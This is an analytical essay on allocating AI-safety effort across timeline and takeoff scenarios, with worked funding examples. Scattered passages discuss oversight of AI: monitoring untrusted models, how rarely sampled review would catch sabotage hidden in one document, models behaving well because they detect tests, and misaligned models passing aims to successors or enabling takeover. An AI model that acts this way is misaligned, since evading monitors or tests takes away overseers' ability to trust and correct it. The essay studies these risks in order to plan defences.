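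Work on the quality of the future includes preventing a small group from seizing power and protecting people's ability to reason together about public questions. Much of this work addresses structural risk, one of the subjects critics call neglected. An organisation that takes an intelligence explosion seriously has concluded that such work probably has the most leverage in later scenarios, where it expects takeoff to be slower. The argument for concentrating on early automation applies mainly to takeover, and it gives little guidance on how much of the total effort should go to preventing takeover.

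### Whether early automation means a fast takeoff

Forethought links early automation to faster progress afterwards, mainly because companies will probably automate software research before the slower work of designing and making chips. An early intelligence explosion would therefore be driven mostly by software, while a later one would depend more on factories. Also, if gains in AI ability are hard to achieve, automation would come later and progress after it would be slower.

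*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, gives some idea of how strongly early automation could be linked to fast takeoff. It reports many simulations run with different assumptions about how AI progress works. The forecasters tracked how quickly progress would feed on itself once AI did all the research, if the only further gains came from better judgement about which experiments to run. In 17% of all simulations, this feedback was at least as strong as in their earlier *AI 2027* model, with each doubling of AI's boost to research taking no more than about 70% as long as the one before. The share was 35% among simulations that produced a superhuman coder in 2027.

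Early automation therefore made such an explosive takeoff about twice as likely in the model, but nearly two-thirds of the early simulations didn't have one. Some of those may still count as fast takeoffs, because growth in computing power and better coding also speed things up. The link is also partly an assumption, because the forecasters specified that if AI improves quickly at coding, it tends to improve quickly at choosing experiments too. The model's results depend on that belief, so they can't confirm it.

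Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, isn't sure the link holds. If automation comes late, companies will have huge amounts of computing power by then, and the first methods that work may use it very inefficiently. AI could then improve extremely quickly by using the same chips more efficiently. On this view, some of the fastest takeoffs could happen if automation comes late, so a funder worried about a fast takeoff would also have reason to prepare for late automation.

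New evidence can also change forecasts of automation's arrival and takeoff speed in opposite directions. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) slightly shortened the AI Futures Project's timelines but somewhat slowed its modelled takeoff. The forecasters had previously ignored the time a company needs to retrain a model before it can benefit from a better algorithm, and including that time made very fast takeoffs less likely. A planner who took earlier automation to mean faster takeoff would have misread this update.

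### If automation comes early but takeoff is slow

In *Not all short timelines are created equal*, Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, suspects that many people who aren't very worried about AI expect this combination. She imagines AI that can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics by 2028. On a fast-takeoff view, AI then improves itself far beyond human ability within months and soon produces technologies that would have taken people centuries. On a slower view, AI first has to automate the physical work of making chips and machines, so the transformation takes years. Sceptics think AI would speed up research only modestly, or just keep it from slowing down. Cotra thinks people who expect a slower takeoff should probably also expect this first milestone later, so she agrees with Forethought about the direction of the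 link.

In a comment on *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (Nesov, 2025), David Manheim argues that superintelligence could still be far off even if an early form of artificial general intelligence arrives soon. He adds that aligning the early systems might not solve alignment for the later, more powerful ones.

If takeoff is slow, several arguments for early work get weaker. Governments and companies would have years after automation to join the effort, so work done beforehand would be a smaller part of the total. Predictions about who will be in charge would hold for the first systems, but become less reliable as takeoff went on. Takeover would also be less likely. Forethought argues that a fast takeoff is riskier because developers plan to use weaker AI systems they trust to train and monitor stronger ones, which works less well when each generation is far ahead of the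 last. In a slow takeoff, developers would have more time to check each system before building the next.

A planner can't apply the full multiplier for early automation to every scenario in which automation comes early. Suppose work against takeover is worth three times as much as usual when automation is early and takeoff is fast, but only the usual amount when automation is early and takeoff is slow. If half of early scenarios lead to a fast takeoff, the work is worth twice as much as usual on average across early scenarios.

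Based on Forethought's own numbers, there may be one effect in the other direction. In Mia's 2027 scenario, the United States has an 85% chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that it could impose its will on everyone else, and a 22% chance of a coup if it does. China has a 10% chance of such a lead, which would bring extreme concentration of power about half the time. Together, these make a total risk of about 24%. For 2035, when Mia expects a slower takeoff and a better-prepared world, the chance of an American coup falls to 10%. Using that figure in the 2027 scenario cuts the total risk to about 14%, lower than in any of Mia's three scenarios. This overstates the effect of a slower takeoff, because part of the improvement comes from better preparation. But a future that follows early automation and a slow takeoff may still be more worth protecting than the 2027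 estimate of 0.21 implies, even though there would be less takeover risk to remove.

Work done now to prevent misuse could gain the most leverage if automation comes early and takeoff is slow. Forethought suggests that the years before superintelligence may carry an unusually high annual risk of catastrophe, for example if AI helps people engineer pandemics before anyone has built good defences. If that risk were 1% a year, the total risk would be 1% over a one-year takeoff and nearly 10% over a ten-year takeoff. The arguments from neglectedness and predictability would also apply to early work on defences, since few people would have prepared and the weak points would be much the same as today's.

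## Hedging, transfer between worlds and the cost of switching late

A planner who can't tell whether automation will come early, or whether takeoff will be fast, may want to spread effort over several possibilities. Diminishing returns, dislike of risk, and the wish to keep options open are three different motives for doing so, though people often call all of it "hedging". Someone who confuses these motives can count the same one twice and spread effort too thinly.

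### Why spread effort at all

Suppose one project does 10 units of good per dollar in a fast takeoff and none otherwise, while another does 3 units per dollar in a slow takeoff and none otherwise. If the chance of a fast takeoff is 30%, the first project does an average of 3 units of good per dollar and the second does 2.1. As long as those figures hold, a donor who wants to do the most good on average should give everything to the first project, despite a 70% chance of achieving nothing. An even split would guarantee some result but lower the average to 2.55 units.

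Diminishing returns change this only once the next dollar given to the first project produces less than 2.1 units of good on average. The donor should then start giving to the second project, but someone maximising expected impact has no reason to spread money further.

A donor who dislikes risk would accept a lower average result for a smaller chance of failure. This makes sense for a family's savings, since losing a home hurts more than gaining a second one helps. It is harder to defend when the aim is to protect other people, because the patients of the tenth hospital matter as much as those of the first. With logarithmic returns, equal leverage and no outside effort, the allocation rule divides money in proportion to each world's probability, as a well-known rule for cautious gamblers does. A funder who follows it and then shifts more money "to be safe" needs a reason other than diminishing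 returns, which the rule already takes into account.

Keeping options open can be worth paying for even if the funder is indifferent to risk. Suppose a funder thinks there is a 70% chance that takeoff will be slow, and expects to find out within four years. Running a small institute on AI and wages for those four years would cost $8 million. If takeoff proves slow, the institute can expand at once, whereas a new one would need three years to hire staff and get to know officials. The funder values each year saved at $5 million. The expected gain is therefore 0.7 × 3 × $5 million, or $10.5 million, which exceeds the cost even if the institute achieves nothing during the four years.

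The gain depends on the evidence arriving in time. If there is only an even chance that four years will settle the question, the expected gain falls to $5.25 million, less than the cost. Toby Ord says in his Forethought paper that uncertainty about timelines is very unlikely to clear up until events are so close that only knee-jerk responses are possible. If the same is true of takeoff speed, option value is a fairly weak reason to keep small projects alive. But a funder who plans to concentrate on fast takeoff now and switch when the evidence comes in has an even bigger problem, because it may come too late to act on.

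### Regret and expected impact

In the interview summarised in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), Ord also warns against choosing plans to minimise regret instead of to maximise impact, which he thinks people do. They avoid long projects because they imagine feeling like a "chump" if AI suddenly made years of their work useless. Even if the risk of finishing too late cut a five-year project's expected value by a fifth or a half, the project would still be the better choice if it could otherwise do 10 or 100 times as much good as the alternative.

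By the same reasoning, a 1-in-5 chance of being too late leaves the book Ord considered writing with 80% of its value, so it is worth writing if a version finished in time would do more than 1.25 times as much good as the best quick alternative. If that alternative is AI safety work, and neglect makes such work three times as valuable now as it would otherwise be, the book has to do more than 3.75 times as much good as that work would without the neglect. For someone who puts the chance of being too late at one in two, it has to do more than six times as much.

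Few people have a long project that is six times as good as their best short one, but someone with a rare chance to found an organisation or rise in a government might easily have one.

The warning about regret also applies to critics of concentration. A funder who moves money into defences against misuse only to avoid looking foolish if takeoff is slow makes the same mistake. The move makes sense if an extra dollar does more good there.

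### Ord's portfolio argument

Ord worries that the AI safety field is betting on AGI arriving early, and he thinks it may underrate work that takes five years or more to produce results. He considers governments' failure to prepare for early arrival the bigger mistake. In the full interview, *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, published by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, he says he was frustrated to hear that everybody should do only work that could show results within about a year. Wiblin says he has never heard anyone go that far, and Ord concedes that such statements may be exaggerations meant to make a slow-moving world hurry up a little.

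His evidence about the field is therefore mostly what he has heard colleagues say, and nobody seems to have measured how much effort goes to each horizon. Delaney suggests in *What timelines to act on* that such an analysis would be interesting.

Ord compares the situation to a town near a volcano, where some experts expect an eruption within a year and others in ten years or more. A year is too short to build earthworks that would divert the lava, so the town needs an evacuation plan. But if it makes only the evacuation plan and the volcano doesn't erupt for a decade, it will have wasted time it could have used to build the earthworks.

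Ord wants the field as a whole to cover each plausible timeline while individuals specialise. Delaney agrees and says, for example, that staff at leading AI developers should concentrate on very short timelines and high-school students on longer ones, even if they all agree about when AI will arrive.

An example with invented numbers shows why. In a year, an engineer at an AI company could do 10 units of good for early scenarios or 4 for late ones, while a student could do 1 unit for early scenarios or 6 for late ones. If both divide their time equally, together they do 5.5 units for early scenarios and 5 for late ones. If the engineer works only on early scenarios and the student only on late ones, they do 10 and 6. So an AI company's safety team may contribute most to a well-hedged field by working only on automated research.

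Ord's argument supports the critics only in part. One of his examples of long-term work is an international treaty against superintelligence, which is meant to prevent AI takeover if there is time to negotiate it. A funder could therefore follow his advice by moving money from quick to slow work on takeover, without giving any more to work on misuse or jobs.

### How much fast-world work helps in a slow world

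Many people who concentrate on early scenarios reply that they are already hedging, because their work will remain useful if automation comes late. One person who responded to Ord's paper expects work aimed at short timelines to transfer well to longer ones and do little harm there, but finds that work aimed at longer timelines transfers less well to short ones. Sarma and colleagues give this view some support in their review for RAND, where they say experience suggests that planning for harder scenarios often produces tools that are also useful in easier ones.

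Transfer can change the best allocation a great deal. Take the earlier weights, probability multiplied by leverage, of 0.9 for the fast world and 0.7 for the slow one, with logarithmic returns and no outside effort. If nothing transfers, 56% of the budget should go to the fast world. Now suppose a tenth of slow-world work also counts in the fast world, and a fifth of fast-world work counts in the slow one. If a funder gives a share *s* to fast-world work, the useful effort in each world is:

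- fast world: *s* + 0.1(1 − *s*)
- slow world: (1 − *s*) + 0.2*s*

The funder chooses the share *s* that maximises 0.9 times the logarithm of useful effort in the fast world plus 0.7 times the logarithm of useful effort in the slow world. The best share is about 65%.

If half of fast-world work counts in the slow world, all the money should go to fast-world work. Spending 100 units this way provides 50 useful units in the slow world. Moving one unit to slow-world work takes 0.9 useful units from the fast world and adds only 0.5 to the slow one. The loss is 0.9 × 0.9/100, or 0.0081, which exceeds the gain of 0.7 × 0.5/50, or 0.0070. Splitting the money becomes better only if less than about 46% of fast-world work counts in the slow world.

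The table shows the share of the budget that should go to fast-world work under different assumptions.

| Slow-world work that counts in the fast world | Fast-world work that counts in the slow world | Share for the fast world, leverage 3 | Share for the fast world, equal leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 56% | 30% |
| 10% | None | 51% | 22% |
| 10% | 20% | 65% | 30% |
| 10% | 50% | 100% | 52% |
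| 50% | 20% | 27% | 0% |

The case for concentration depends on transfer running mainly from fast-world work to the slow world. If half of slow-world work counted in a fast takeoff and only a fifth of fast-world work counted in a slow one, most of the money should go to slow-world work even with leverage at 3. Outside effort on slow-world risks strengthens the case for concentration. If other people already supply 60 units there, as in the original example, a transfer of one-fifth is enough to justify giving all 100 units to the fast world.

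Overestimating how much work transfers between worlds is a bigger mistake than underestimating it. A funder who believes that half of fast-world work transfers will spend the whole budget on the fast world. This is equivalent to losing about 16% of the budget if only a fifth transfers, and about 50% if only a twentieth does. A funder who assumes that a fifth transfers when half actually does loses the equivalent of about 8%.

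The example also treats the slow world as one problem, though fast-world work may help with some of its risks and not others. Suppose the slow world's weight is split equally between misuse and structural risks, each with its own logarithmic returns. Suppose also that half of fast-world work counts toward reducing misuse and none of it toward reducing structural risks. The funder should then give about 76% to the fast world, 24% to structural risks and nothing directly to misuse. So even generous assumptions about transfer don't justify neglecting structural risks unless other people are funding that work.

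### Which projects carry over

Nobody has measured the transfer of real safety work. The ratings below are judgements, based on what each kind of work does.

| Work | Useful in a slow takeoff if built for a fast one | Useful in a fast takeoff if built for a slow one | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | High | Medium | Skill at hacking or bioweapons matters in both; sabotage of research matters mostly in a fast takeoff |
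| Information security at AI companies | High | High | Thieves could misuse a stolen model in either case |
| Monitoring of AI systems | Medium | Medium | Companies can adapt tools that watch research agents to watch customers |
| Transparency rules | Medium | Medium | Much depends on whether the rules cover models that companies use only internally |
| Biosecurity | High | Medium | Vaccines and air filters work against any engineered pandemic but take years to deploy |
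| Labour policy | Low | Low to medium | Retraining needs other jobs for people to move into; cash benefits don't |

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* shows why monitoring could transfer. The company plans to prevent misuse by screening users' requests with automated classifiers and limiting dangerous abilities to vetted customers. It plans to limit harm from a misaligned model by treating the model as an untrusted insider, monitoring its actions and restricting its access. Much of the software could serve both purposes, but each also needs separate work, because a hacker makes many attempts to get round a filter, while a misaligned research agent may know the company's code better than its monitors do.

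The paper also claims some benefit in reducing structural risks. If developers can train a model to follow any chosen target, regulators can require behaviour that they couldn't otherwise specify precisely. That would help a government that has already decided what to require, but it wouldn't help with the harder job of agreeing on the rules, or replace lost wages.

For a rough overall figure, suppose a funder splits its fast-takeoff money equally between security and evaluations (where half the work transfers) and research on aligning automated AI researchers (where a tenth does). Average transfer is then 30%, and if leverage is 3, about 75% of the budget should go to the fast world. Within that 75%, the funder should favour projects that transfer well over equally good ones that don't.

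Some work may do harm if AI arrives late. In his Forethought paper, Ord worries that after years without dramatic change, people will treat warnings about AI risk as discredited. He advises against saying things that would have that effect, and against compromising one's values to please whoever runs today's leading companies and governments. A campaign that wins attention by predicting dramatic change by 2027 could leave its organisers with less influence in 2032 than if they had never run it.

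### Work that takes years in sequence

The other half of the defence is that long-term work can wait. If automation hasn't arrived by 2030, the safety field will probably be larger and richer, and can turn to slower projects then. Researchers would also know more about the world they were preparing for. *Timelines to what?* distinguishes research aimed at later dates, which has to guess at conditions that may be quite different from today's, from a master's degree, which is flexible and useful in many futures. Even in a fast takeoff, unfinished research may be useful, because people could direct capable AI systems to continue it.

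Forethought accepts part of this argument. It expects work aimed at short timelines to build a research community that could turn to other problems if automation came later. But it also says that putting off all long-term work would have drawbacks. Outreach to high-school students takes years to produce researchers, and a political candidate who wins a state office needs time to reach a more powerful one. Building a strong AI safety community in China would probably also take a long time, and is more likely to matter if AI comes late.

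More money often can't shorten such work by much. Suppose a country needs eight years to set up a new system of unemployment benefits, and spends six of them waiting for elections, votes and trials of the system. Doubling the staff would cut the other two years to one, so the system would still take seven years.

A delay also has lasting effects on a new research field. If a field grows by 10 to 25% a year, one that starts now will always be 1.5 to 2.4 times as large as one that starts four years later, unless extra money makes the later one grow faster. Extra money often can't do this at first, because a new field might have five experienced people, who can supervise only a handful of students.

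Treaties are also difficult because people need time to think of ways to enforce them. Ord gives an example from the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to reduce the number of bombers that could reach each other's territory. Eventually somebody thought of sawing the planes in half on the runway and dragging the halves apart, so that the other side's spy planes could see the damage. Ord thinks this idea was possible only after both governments had accepted destroying weapons they had already built. He suspects that many people who say nobody could verify a treaty on AI have thought about it for less than a day. Possible methods include chips that report their location, physical inspections and matched destruction of computing capacity.

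The claim that long-term work can wait therefore holds for detailed policy papers but not for institutions, treaties and new fields. A planner in 2025 who saw a 70% chance of a slow takeoff had good reason to start some of these at once, even on a small scale. The early years of work on benefits systems and treaties cost little compared with the programme that might follow, and later spending cannot make up for the lost time.

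### Plans that hold up across timelines

Sarma and colleagues try to avoid the choice by looking for investments that would be useful whether transformative AI arrives in 2030, in 2050 or through an entirely new method. For governments, they list technical expertise, strong capacity to evaluate AI systems, ways of tracking what AI can do, and forums for international coordination. For AI companies, they recommend safety research and evaluation, and for research funders, better forecasting and measurement.

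Nearly everything on this list helps people learn what is happening or prepare to respond. None of it directly protects a hospital's computers or pays a worker who has lost a job. Its value is mainly option value, so it depends on people acting on what they learn. Sarma and colleagues suggest reassessing plans when AI can complete software projects of several weeks by itself, or when it automates more than half of AI research. But they warn against relying on such thresholds as automatic triggers, since AI has already passed professional exams and scored near the maximum on hard tests without much change in policy.

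They also set out the usual argument for favouring short timelines, which is that being unprepared would do far more harm than preparing too soon. They object that this argument could justify almost any amount of precautionary spending. Money spent on speculative scenarios can't go to other problems, and badly designed rules can protect large companies from smaller rivals. These harms are easy to overlook because they build up slowly and nobody can count the inventions that never happened. Both sides of the dispute over automated research can also use the argument, since a critic can say just as fairly that being unprepared for a wave of AI-assisted attacks would do more harm than preparing too soon.

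Sarma and colleagues propose different planning timelines for different policy areas. Security policy should assume the shorter plausible timelines and respond as soon as a model shows a dangerous ability, before the company releases it. Help for workers can wait until job losses are visible, but governments need to prepare the money, laws and administration years ahead. They acknowledge that much of this preparation would not be ready under the shortest credible timelines, and so recommend starting immediately with whatever can be done quickly.

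Google DeepMind reasoned more narrowly in 2025. The company was highly uncertain about timelines but found it plausible that by 2030 AI would match the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. It therefore wanted an "anytime" approach, using safety measures it could quickly add to current methods of training AI. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* leaves out basic research that might take many years, though it accepts that such research could bring greater safety benefits.

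The company could justify this approach without thinking early arrival was likely, as long as it thought having nothing ready would be disastrous. It also considered how the plan could fail. If current methods stopped improving, much of the research would become less relevant, but the need for it would fall too. That need would fall less for misuse than for takeover, because criminals could keep using existing models. If a new way of building AI replaced current methods, many of the plans would no longer apply. If every company leaves the slower research to somebody else, universities and foundations have to pay for it.

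### When everyone makes the same bet

Suppose ten funders each back a project with a 30% chance of success. If the projects succeed or fail independently, the chance that all ten fail is about 3%. If all ten succeed in a fast takeoff and fail otherwise, and a fast takeoff has a 30% chance, the chance that all ten fail is 70%. The average number of successes is three in both cases, so correlation doesn't matter to someone who values each success equally. It matters a great deal if the first success is worth much more than the tenth, as when returns diminish across the whole field.

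Some effective altruists draw a similar lesson from the recent growth in AI safety funding. They argue that when money was scarce, the main danger was backing the wrong projects, but now it is missing good ones that don't fit funders' usual ways of judging. They want people with different backgrounds and assumptions to choose many small grants, with a review after six to twelve months and more money for the projects that have worked.

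Trying a variety of methods is good advice for a field that knows little about which ones work, but it doesn't solve the problem of uncertainty about takeoff speed. Its supporters recommend variety even if they assume advanced AI is coming soon. A funder could back ten different approaches to aligning automated researchers, some mathematical and some drawn from psychology, and all ten would still do little for a worker who loses a job in a slow takeoff. To make its projects less dependent on the same takeoff speed, the funder needs some that are useful in different worlds.

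Donors' wealth can add to the correlation. Forethought notes that the AI safety community will probably be fairly rich if automation comes early, because it has invested in leading AI companies. If automation comes later, a slump is more likely to have cut those companies' value by then. Suppose a donor has $100 million in AI shares that would be worth $300 million in a fast takeoff and $50 million after a slump. If the donor waits for proof that progress is slow before funding work for that world, the donor will have lost half the money. The donor could avoid this by funding some slow-world work now, or by selling enough shares to set money aside for it.

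## Whether automated research multiplies other risks

Supporters of the focus on automated AI research also argue that automation would make nearly every other danger from AI worse. They conclude that making automation safer or slower also helps protect people against engineered pandemics, cyberattacks and coups. Field and colleagues heard the first claim in most of their interviews. If the second is also right, critics can't treat money spent on reducing the risks of automated research as money withheld from work on misuse and structural risks.

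### How faster research could worsen other dangers

Automated AI research could worsen other risks by making harmful capabilities arrive sooner, leaving institutions less time to respond, and giving power to whoever controls the automated researchers.

Suppose that at the human pace of research, a model able to guide a novice through making a pandemic virus would arrive in 2034. A country plans to have air filters in public buildings and rapid vaccine production by 2033. If automation brings the model forward to 2030, the country is exposed for three years. The company that builds the model may not intend it to have this ability. Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, points out that dangerous abilities are often closely related to the ones companies want. In one experiment Lermen cites, researchers trained open-source models on chemistry answers from models with safeguards,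 and the open-source models became better at dangerous chemistry too.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse expect faster research to bring many such problems at once. Insect-sized armed drones, one for each person on Earth, could fit in one large aircraft hangar. A much bigger industrial base could produce much bigger nuclear arsenals. Governments would also have to decide what rights to give AI systems that might be conscious, and who may claim resources in space. The same few officials and legislators would have to deal with all these problems.

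MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate the loss of time by imagining the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that with only 24 hours to decide, they would probably have taken a far riskier course. Elections, court cases and treaty talks mostly take the same amount of time however fast technology moves. If technology moved ten times as fast, a legislature that took four years to pass a law would fall behind by the equivalent of forty years of progress at today's pace.

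Concentration of power doesn't require misaligned AI. Today even a dictator needs soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse orders or change sides. An army and civil service of AI systems that obey one leader would remove that check. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the danger of people seizing power with AI to come before that of AI takeover, since AI systems could take control more easily with help from people who already have some power. Whoever seized power would then control any later, more capable AI, so nobody else could use it to restore the balance of power.

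### Rapid change without self-improving AI

Much of this could happen even if AI never set off an intelligence explosion. MacAskill and Moorhouse think there is a roughly even chance that AI improving its own software would accelerate progress, but their conservative scenario leaves that feedback out. In it, AI matches humanity's total research effort just as companies can no longer make their training runs larger. Software efficiency and the number of chips available to run models keep growing, but more slowly than now. Even so, AI research effort grows about fivefold a year, or roughly ten-million-fold over a decade, while human research effort grows about 4% a year.

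Progress would grow much less than effort, because ideas get harder to find and researchers duplicate some of one another's work. Allowing for both effects, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that a 600-fold increase in effort over ten years would be enough to produce as much technological progress as a century at the current rate. They raise this to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce laboratory equipment, but in their conservative scenario effort still grows by a thousand times the required amount.

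However, if research advanced by a century on average, most of that progress could be in mathematics and computer science, where researchers need few physical experiments. It might help criminals break into computers, but someone making a biological virus would still need a laboratory, materials and practical skill. The average rate of progress is therefore a poor guide to how much any one danger would grow.

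The scenario also poses a problem for concentrating safety effort on automated AI research. If AI would speed up biology, robotics and weapons design even without improving itself, preventing a self-improvement loop would remove only part of the acceleration.

### The dangers of a brief acceleration

Toby Ord thinks an intelligence explosion is unlikely, but he told 80,000 Hours that even a temporary acceleration could be dangerous in at least four ways. He uses a rule of thumb from Tom Davidson, who models AI takeoff, that five years of AI progress might happen in one year before the pace levels off.

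Ord worries that automating AI research would speed up work on AI's abilities more than work on alignment or governance. Companies would then be less prepared to control AI at each level of ability than they would have been without automation. He also worries that a misaligned model could build its aims into its successors.

Society would also lose the chance to learn from weaker models, as people learned from a few slow cars before fast cars filled the roads. If five years of progress happened in one, the model due in 2032 might appear in 2027, and nobody would have seen the troublesome but manageable models in between. Finally, a company one year behind the leader when the acceleration began could soon be five years behind, measured at the old pace. That would encourage companies to race and would concentrate power in the winner.

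Inheritance makes AI takeover more likely but gives a terrorist no new abilities, so it doesn't multiply other risks. The other three could all make misuse or structural risks worse. A government that has never dealt with a small AI-assisted outbreak, for example, is less likely to be ready for a large one.

How much automated research worsens other risks depends on where progress levels off. Ord observes that if the previous five years of AI progress had happened in one year, that year would have been very disruptive but would have ended with a fairly manageable technology. Another five years of progress might take AI past the point where people can control it. He also thinks different dangers may need different remedies. Limiting the pace of research would preserve the intermediate models and keep the leader's advantage small. Checking models for hidden aims would help prevent later models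 from inheriting them, but it wouldn't slow research.

### Whether safety research would keep up

Lermen argues that automation would favour capabilities research, which is work on AI's abilities. An AI doing this research can change a model, run a test and keep the change if the score rises. The best publicly reported scores on one widely used test of fixing real software faults rose from about 20% in 2024 to more than 85% by early 2026. No comparable score measures whether a model is honest or would accept correction. A model may also behave well only because it recognises that it is being tested. When Anthropic examined the internal activity of its Mythos Preview model during tests, it found signs of such recognition in 29% of transcripts, although the model mentioned it in only about 1%.

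People would also have trouble following the research. Lermen imagines 10,000 AI agents each writing 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, or about a trillion a day. A thousand people reading full time at 250 words a minute would read about 100 million words a day. The agents would write about 10,000 times as much as the people could read. If the number of agents grows with the world's AI computing power, which has been doubling every seven months, the ratio will reach about a million after four years.

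Nobody needs to read everything the agents write, just as the head of a laboratory can supervise people by looking at their results without following every thought. Agents may also write more slowly than Lermen assumes, but if each wrote a tenth as fast and spent half its time idle, together they would still write 500 times as much as the readers could read.

Reading a random sample would catch common faults but miss rare ones. If reviewers read one document in 10,000, they would find about ten instances of a fault that appears in 100,000 documents. They would have a 1-in-10,000 chance of finding sabotage confined to one document. They could ask another AI system to search for it, but they would need to know that this system was reliable, which is a problem alignment research has yet to solve. Lermen also expects people to check less carefully once the first few rounds of work turn out well.

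Jan Wehner, a technical governance researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, tried to forecast which fields AI would speed up first. Wehner scored five areas of safety research and five of capabilities research on seven factors, including how easily researchers can tell whether an idea has worked. The scores combined Wehner's judgements with ratings from several AI models. Capabilities research averaged 6.4 out of 10 and safety research 5.2, so Wehner expects AI to make most areas of capabilities research ten times as fast before it does the same for safety research.

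Work on the software that lets models act as agents scored highest, at 7.4, and alignment theory scored lowest, at 4.0. But improving the methods for a model's initial training, which is central to AI progress, scored only 5.4, below both testing models for dangerous abilities and research on AI control. These improvements take a great deal of computing power.

Wehner spent about a week on the forecast and warns that it is sensitive to the weight of each factor. The weight on computing power matters most. Safety research needs less computing power, and in Wehner's scores this helps safety almost as much as clear feedback helps capabilities. If computing power counted for twice as much, the gap between the averages would shrink from 1.2 points to about 0.1. The forecast therefore gives Lermen's view modest support, and at a company short of chips, safety research might speed up as much as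 capabilities research.

The gap may also change as AI improves. Owen Cotton-Barratt calls the investment needed to keep AI safe a "safety tax" and expects it to be highest when AI is mildly or moderately superhuman. Systems about as capable as people would struggle to take over, because the companies running them would have far more power and could watch for signs of trouble. By the time AI was vastly superhuman, researchers would probably have worked out general methods for making it safe. In between, AI might have automated some fields of research and not others, so capabilities could get furthest ahead of safety.

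Cotton-Barratt isn't very confident in this picture, and he notes that uneven automation could also put safety ahead. If the picture is right, preparations made now should include political agreements to pay for expensive safety work in the middle period, as well as technical work on the first human-level systems.

Lermen and Wehner both compare capabilities research with safety research on AI itself. Capabilities research could also advance faster than vaccine development and hospital security, but whether it does depends on different obstacles, such as clinical trials and hospital budgets.

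### Using AI to speed up defences

Automation can also help people protect themselves. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025), in *AI Tools for Existential Security*, describe three groups of tools for this. The first helps people understand what is coming, and includes AI forecasters and fact-checkers. The second helps rivals reach agreements, for example by negotiating on their behalf. The third deals with particular risks, and includes AI that does alignment research.

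Even a small change in timing can be valuable if it means a defence is ready before the danger arrives. In the earlier example, automation brought the dangerous model forward to 2030, three years before the country's filters and vaccines were ready. If AI also helped engineers finish those defences by 2029, the country would avoid those three years of exposure.

People can prepare defensive tools before the AI needed to run them exists. They can collect the data a tool will need, build the software around it, and persuade companies to reserve computing power for it. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt add that one group can often do this alone, whereas delaying a dangerous ability may require wide agreement. A philanthropist who can't persuade rival companies to slow down can still pay for a better system to detect new pathogens.

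One objection is that work on useful tools might speed up AI in general. Forethought answers in *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) that some tools, such as automated negotiators, are peripheral to AI progress. This answer is good for negotiators but weaker for automated alignment research, because a company could use much of the same software to automate capabilities research.

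The bigger problem is getting defences into use. AI might find a flaw in a hospital's software in minutes, but the hospital still has to install the fix on hundreds of machines without interrupting care, and an attacker needs only one machine that staff missed. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend stockpiling protective equipment and fitting indoor spaces with far-ultraviolet light, which kills germs. Better AI could improve the designs, but people would still have to manufacture and install the lamps. MacAskill and Moorhouse also pointed out in 2025 that British and American civil servants doing sensitive work couldn't easily use the best models available to the public. A government can change the rules restricting access cheaply, but the change would help only if made before a crisis.

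Automation is therefore unlikely to multiply every danger equally. It might even reduce the danger where defenders can use new software at once. It probably multiplies danger most where an attack needs little more than software or information but the defence needs factories, construction or new laws.

### What multiplication implies for effort

Suppose there are four risks, each with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a fast takeoff triples all of them. The total rises from 4% to 12%. (If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 11.5%, so simple addition is close enough.) Cutting the multiplier from 3 to 2 lowers the total by four percentage points, to 8%.

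The multiplier also raises the value of work on each separate risk, even though it looks like a strong argument for working on automated research. If automation triples a risk from 1% to 3%, halving that risk removes 1.5 percentage points instead of 0.5. So someone who believes automation will triple the danger of engineered pandemics should also believe that each success against them is worth three times as much.

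Cutting the multiplier by 10% removes 10% of the total risk, while cutting one of the four risks by 10% removes only 2.5%. A dollar is therefore better spent on a single risk only if it would cut that risk by more than four times the percentage by which it would cut the multiplier. Suppose a $100 million campaign for limits on automated research has a 5% chance of cutting the multiplier from 3 to 2. On average, it would remove 0.2 points of risk. If spending the same money on biosecurity would cut the pandemic risk by a tenth, that would remove 0.3 points. The campaign would be the better choice if its chance of success were 10%, because it would then remove 0.4 points. The choice depends on how much each reduction would cost, and nobody has good estimates of that.

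It also depends on how likely a fast takeoff is. The table assumes that each of the four risks stays at 1% without one.

| Chance of a fast takeoff | Points removed by cutting the multiplier from 3 to 2 | Points removed by halving one risk |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.0 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 30% | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 10% | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0% | 0 | 0.5 |

The two are equally valuable when the chance is about 17%. That is near the middle of the 1% to 36% range that was reasonable in 2025, so either choice was defensible even if both required the same resources. Halving one risk does some good in every row because the benefit doesn't depend on a fast takeoff.

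Much work on automated research doesn't lower the multiplier. A treaty that limits the pace of research would, and rules that stop one company from getting far ahead might. Research on aligning automated researchers mainly reduces the risk of AI takeover, which is one of the four risks. It could even raise the multiplier if it made companies confident enough to automate more quickly. Suppose such research halves the takeover risk before multiplication, but the extra speed raises the multiplier from 3 to 3.5. The total becomes 3.5 × 3.5%, or 12.25%, slightly worse than before. A project on automated research protects against pandemics only if it changes how fast dangerous abilities arrive, how well people can respond, or who controls the AI.

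People also disagree about how to lower the multiplier. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest, among other things, starting the intelligence explosion sooner. Faster progress on algorithms now would leave less room for improvement once AI took over the research, so the fastest period might be less extreme. This would be risky, because nobody knows at what point the feedback would begin to sustain itself.

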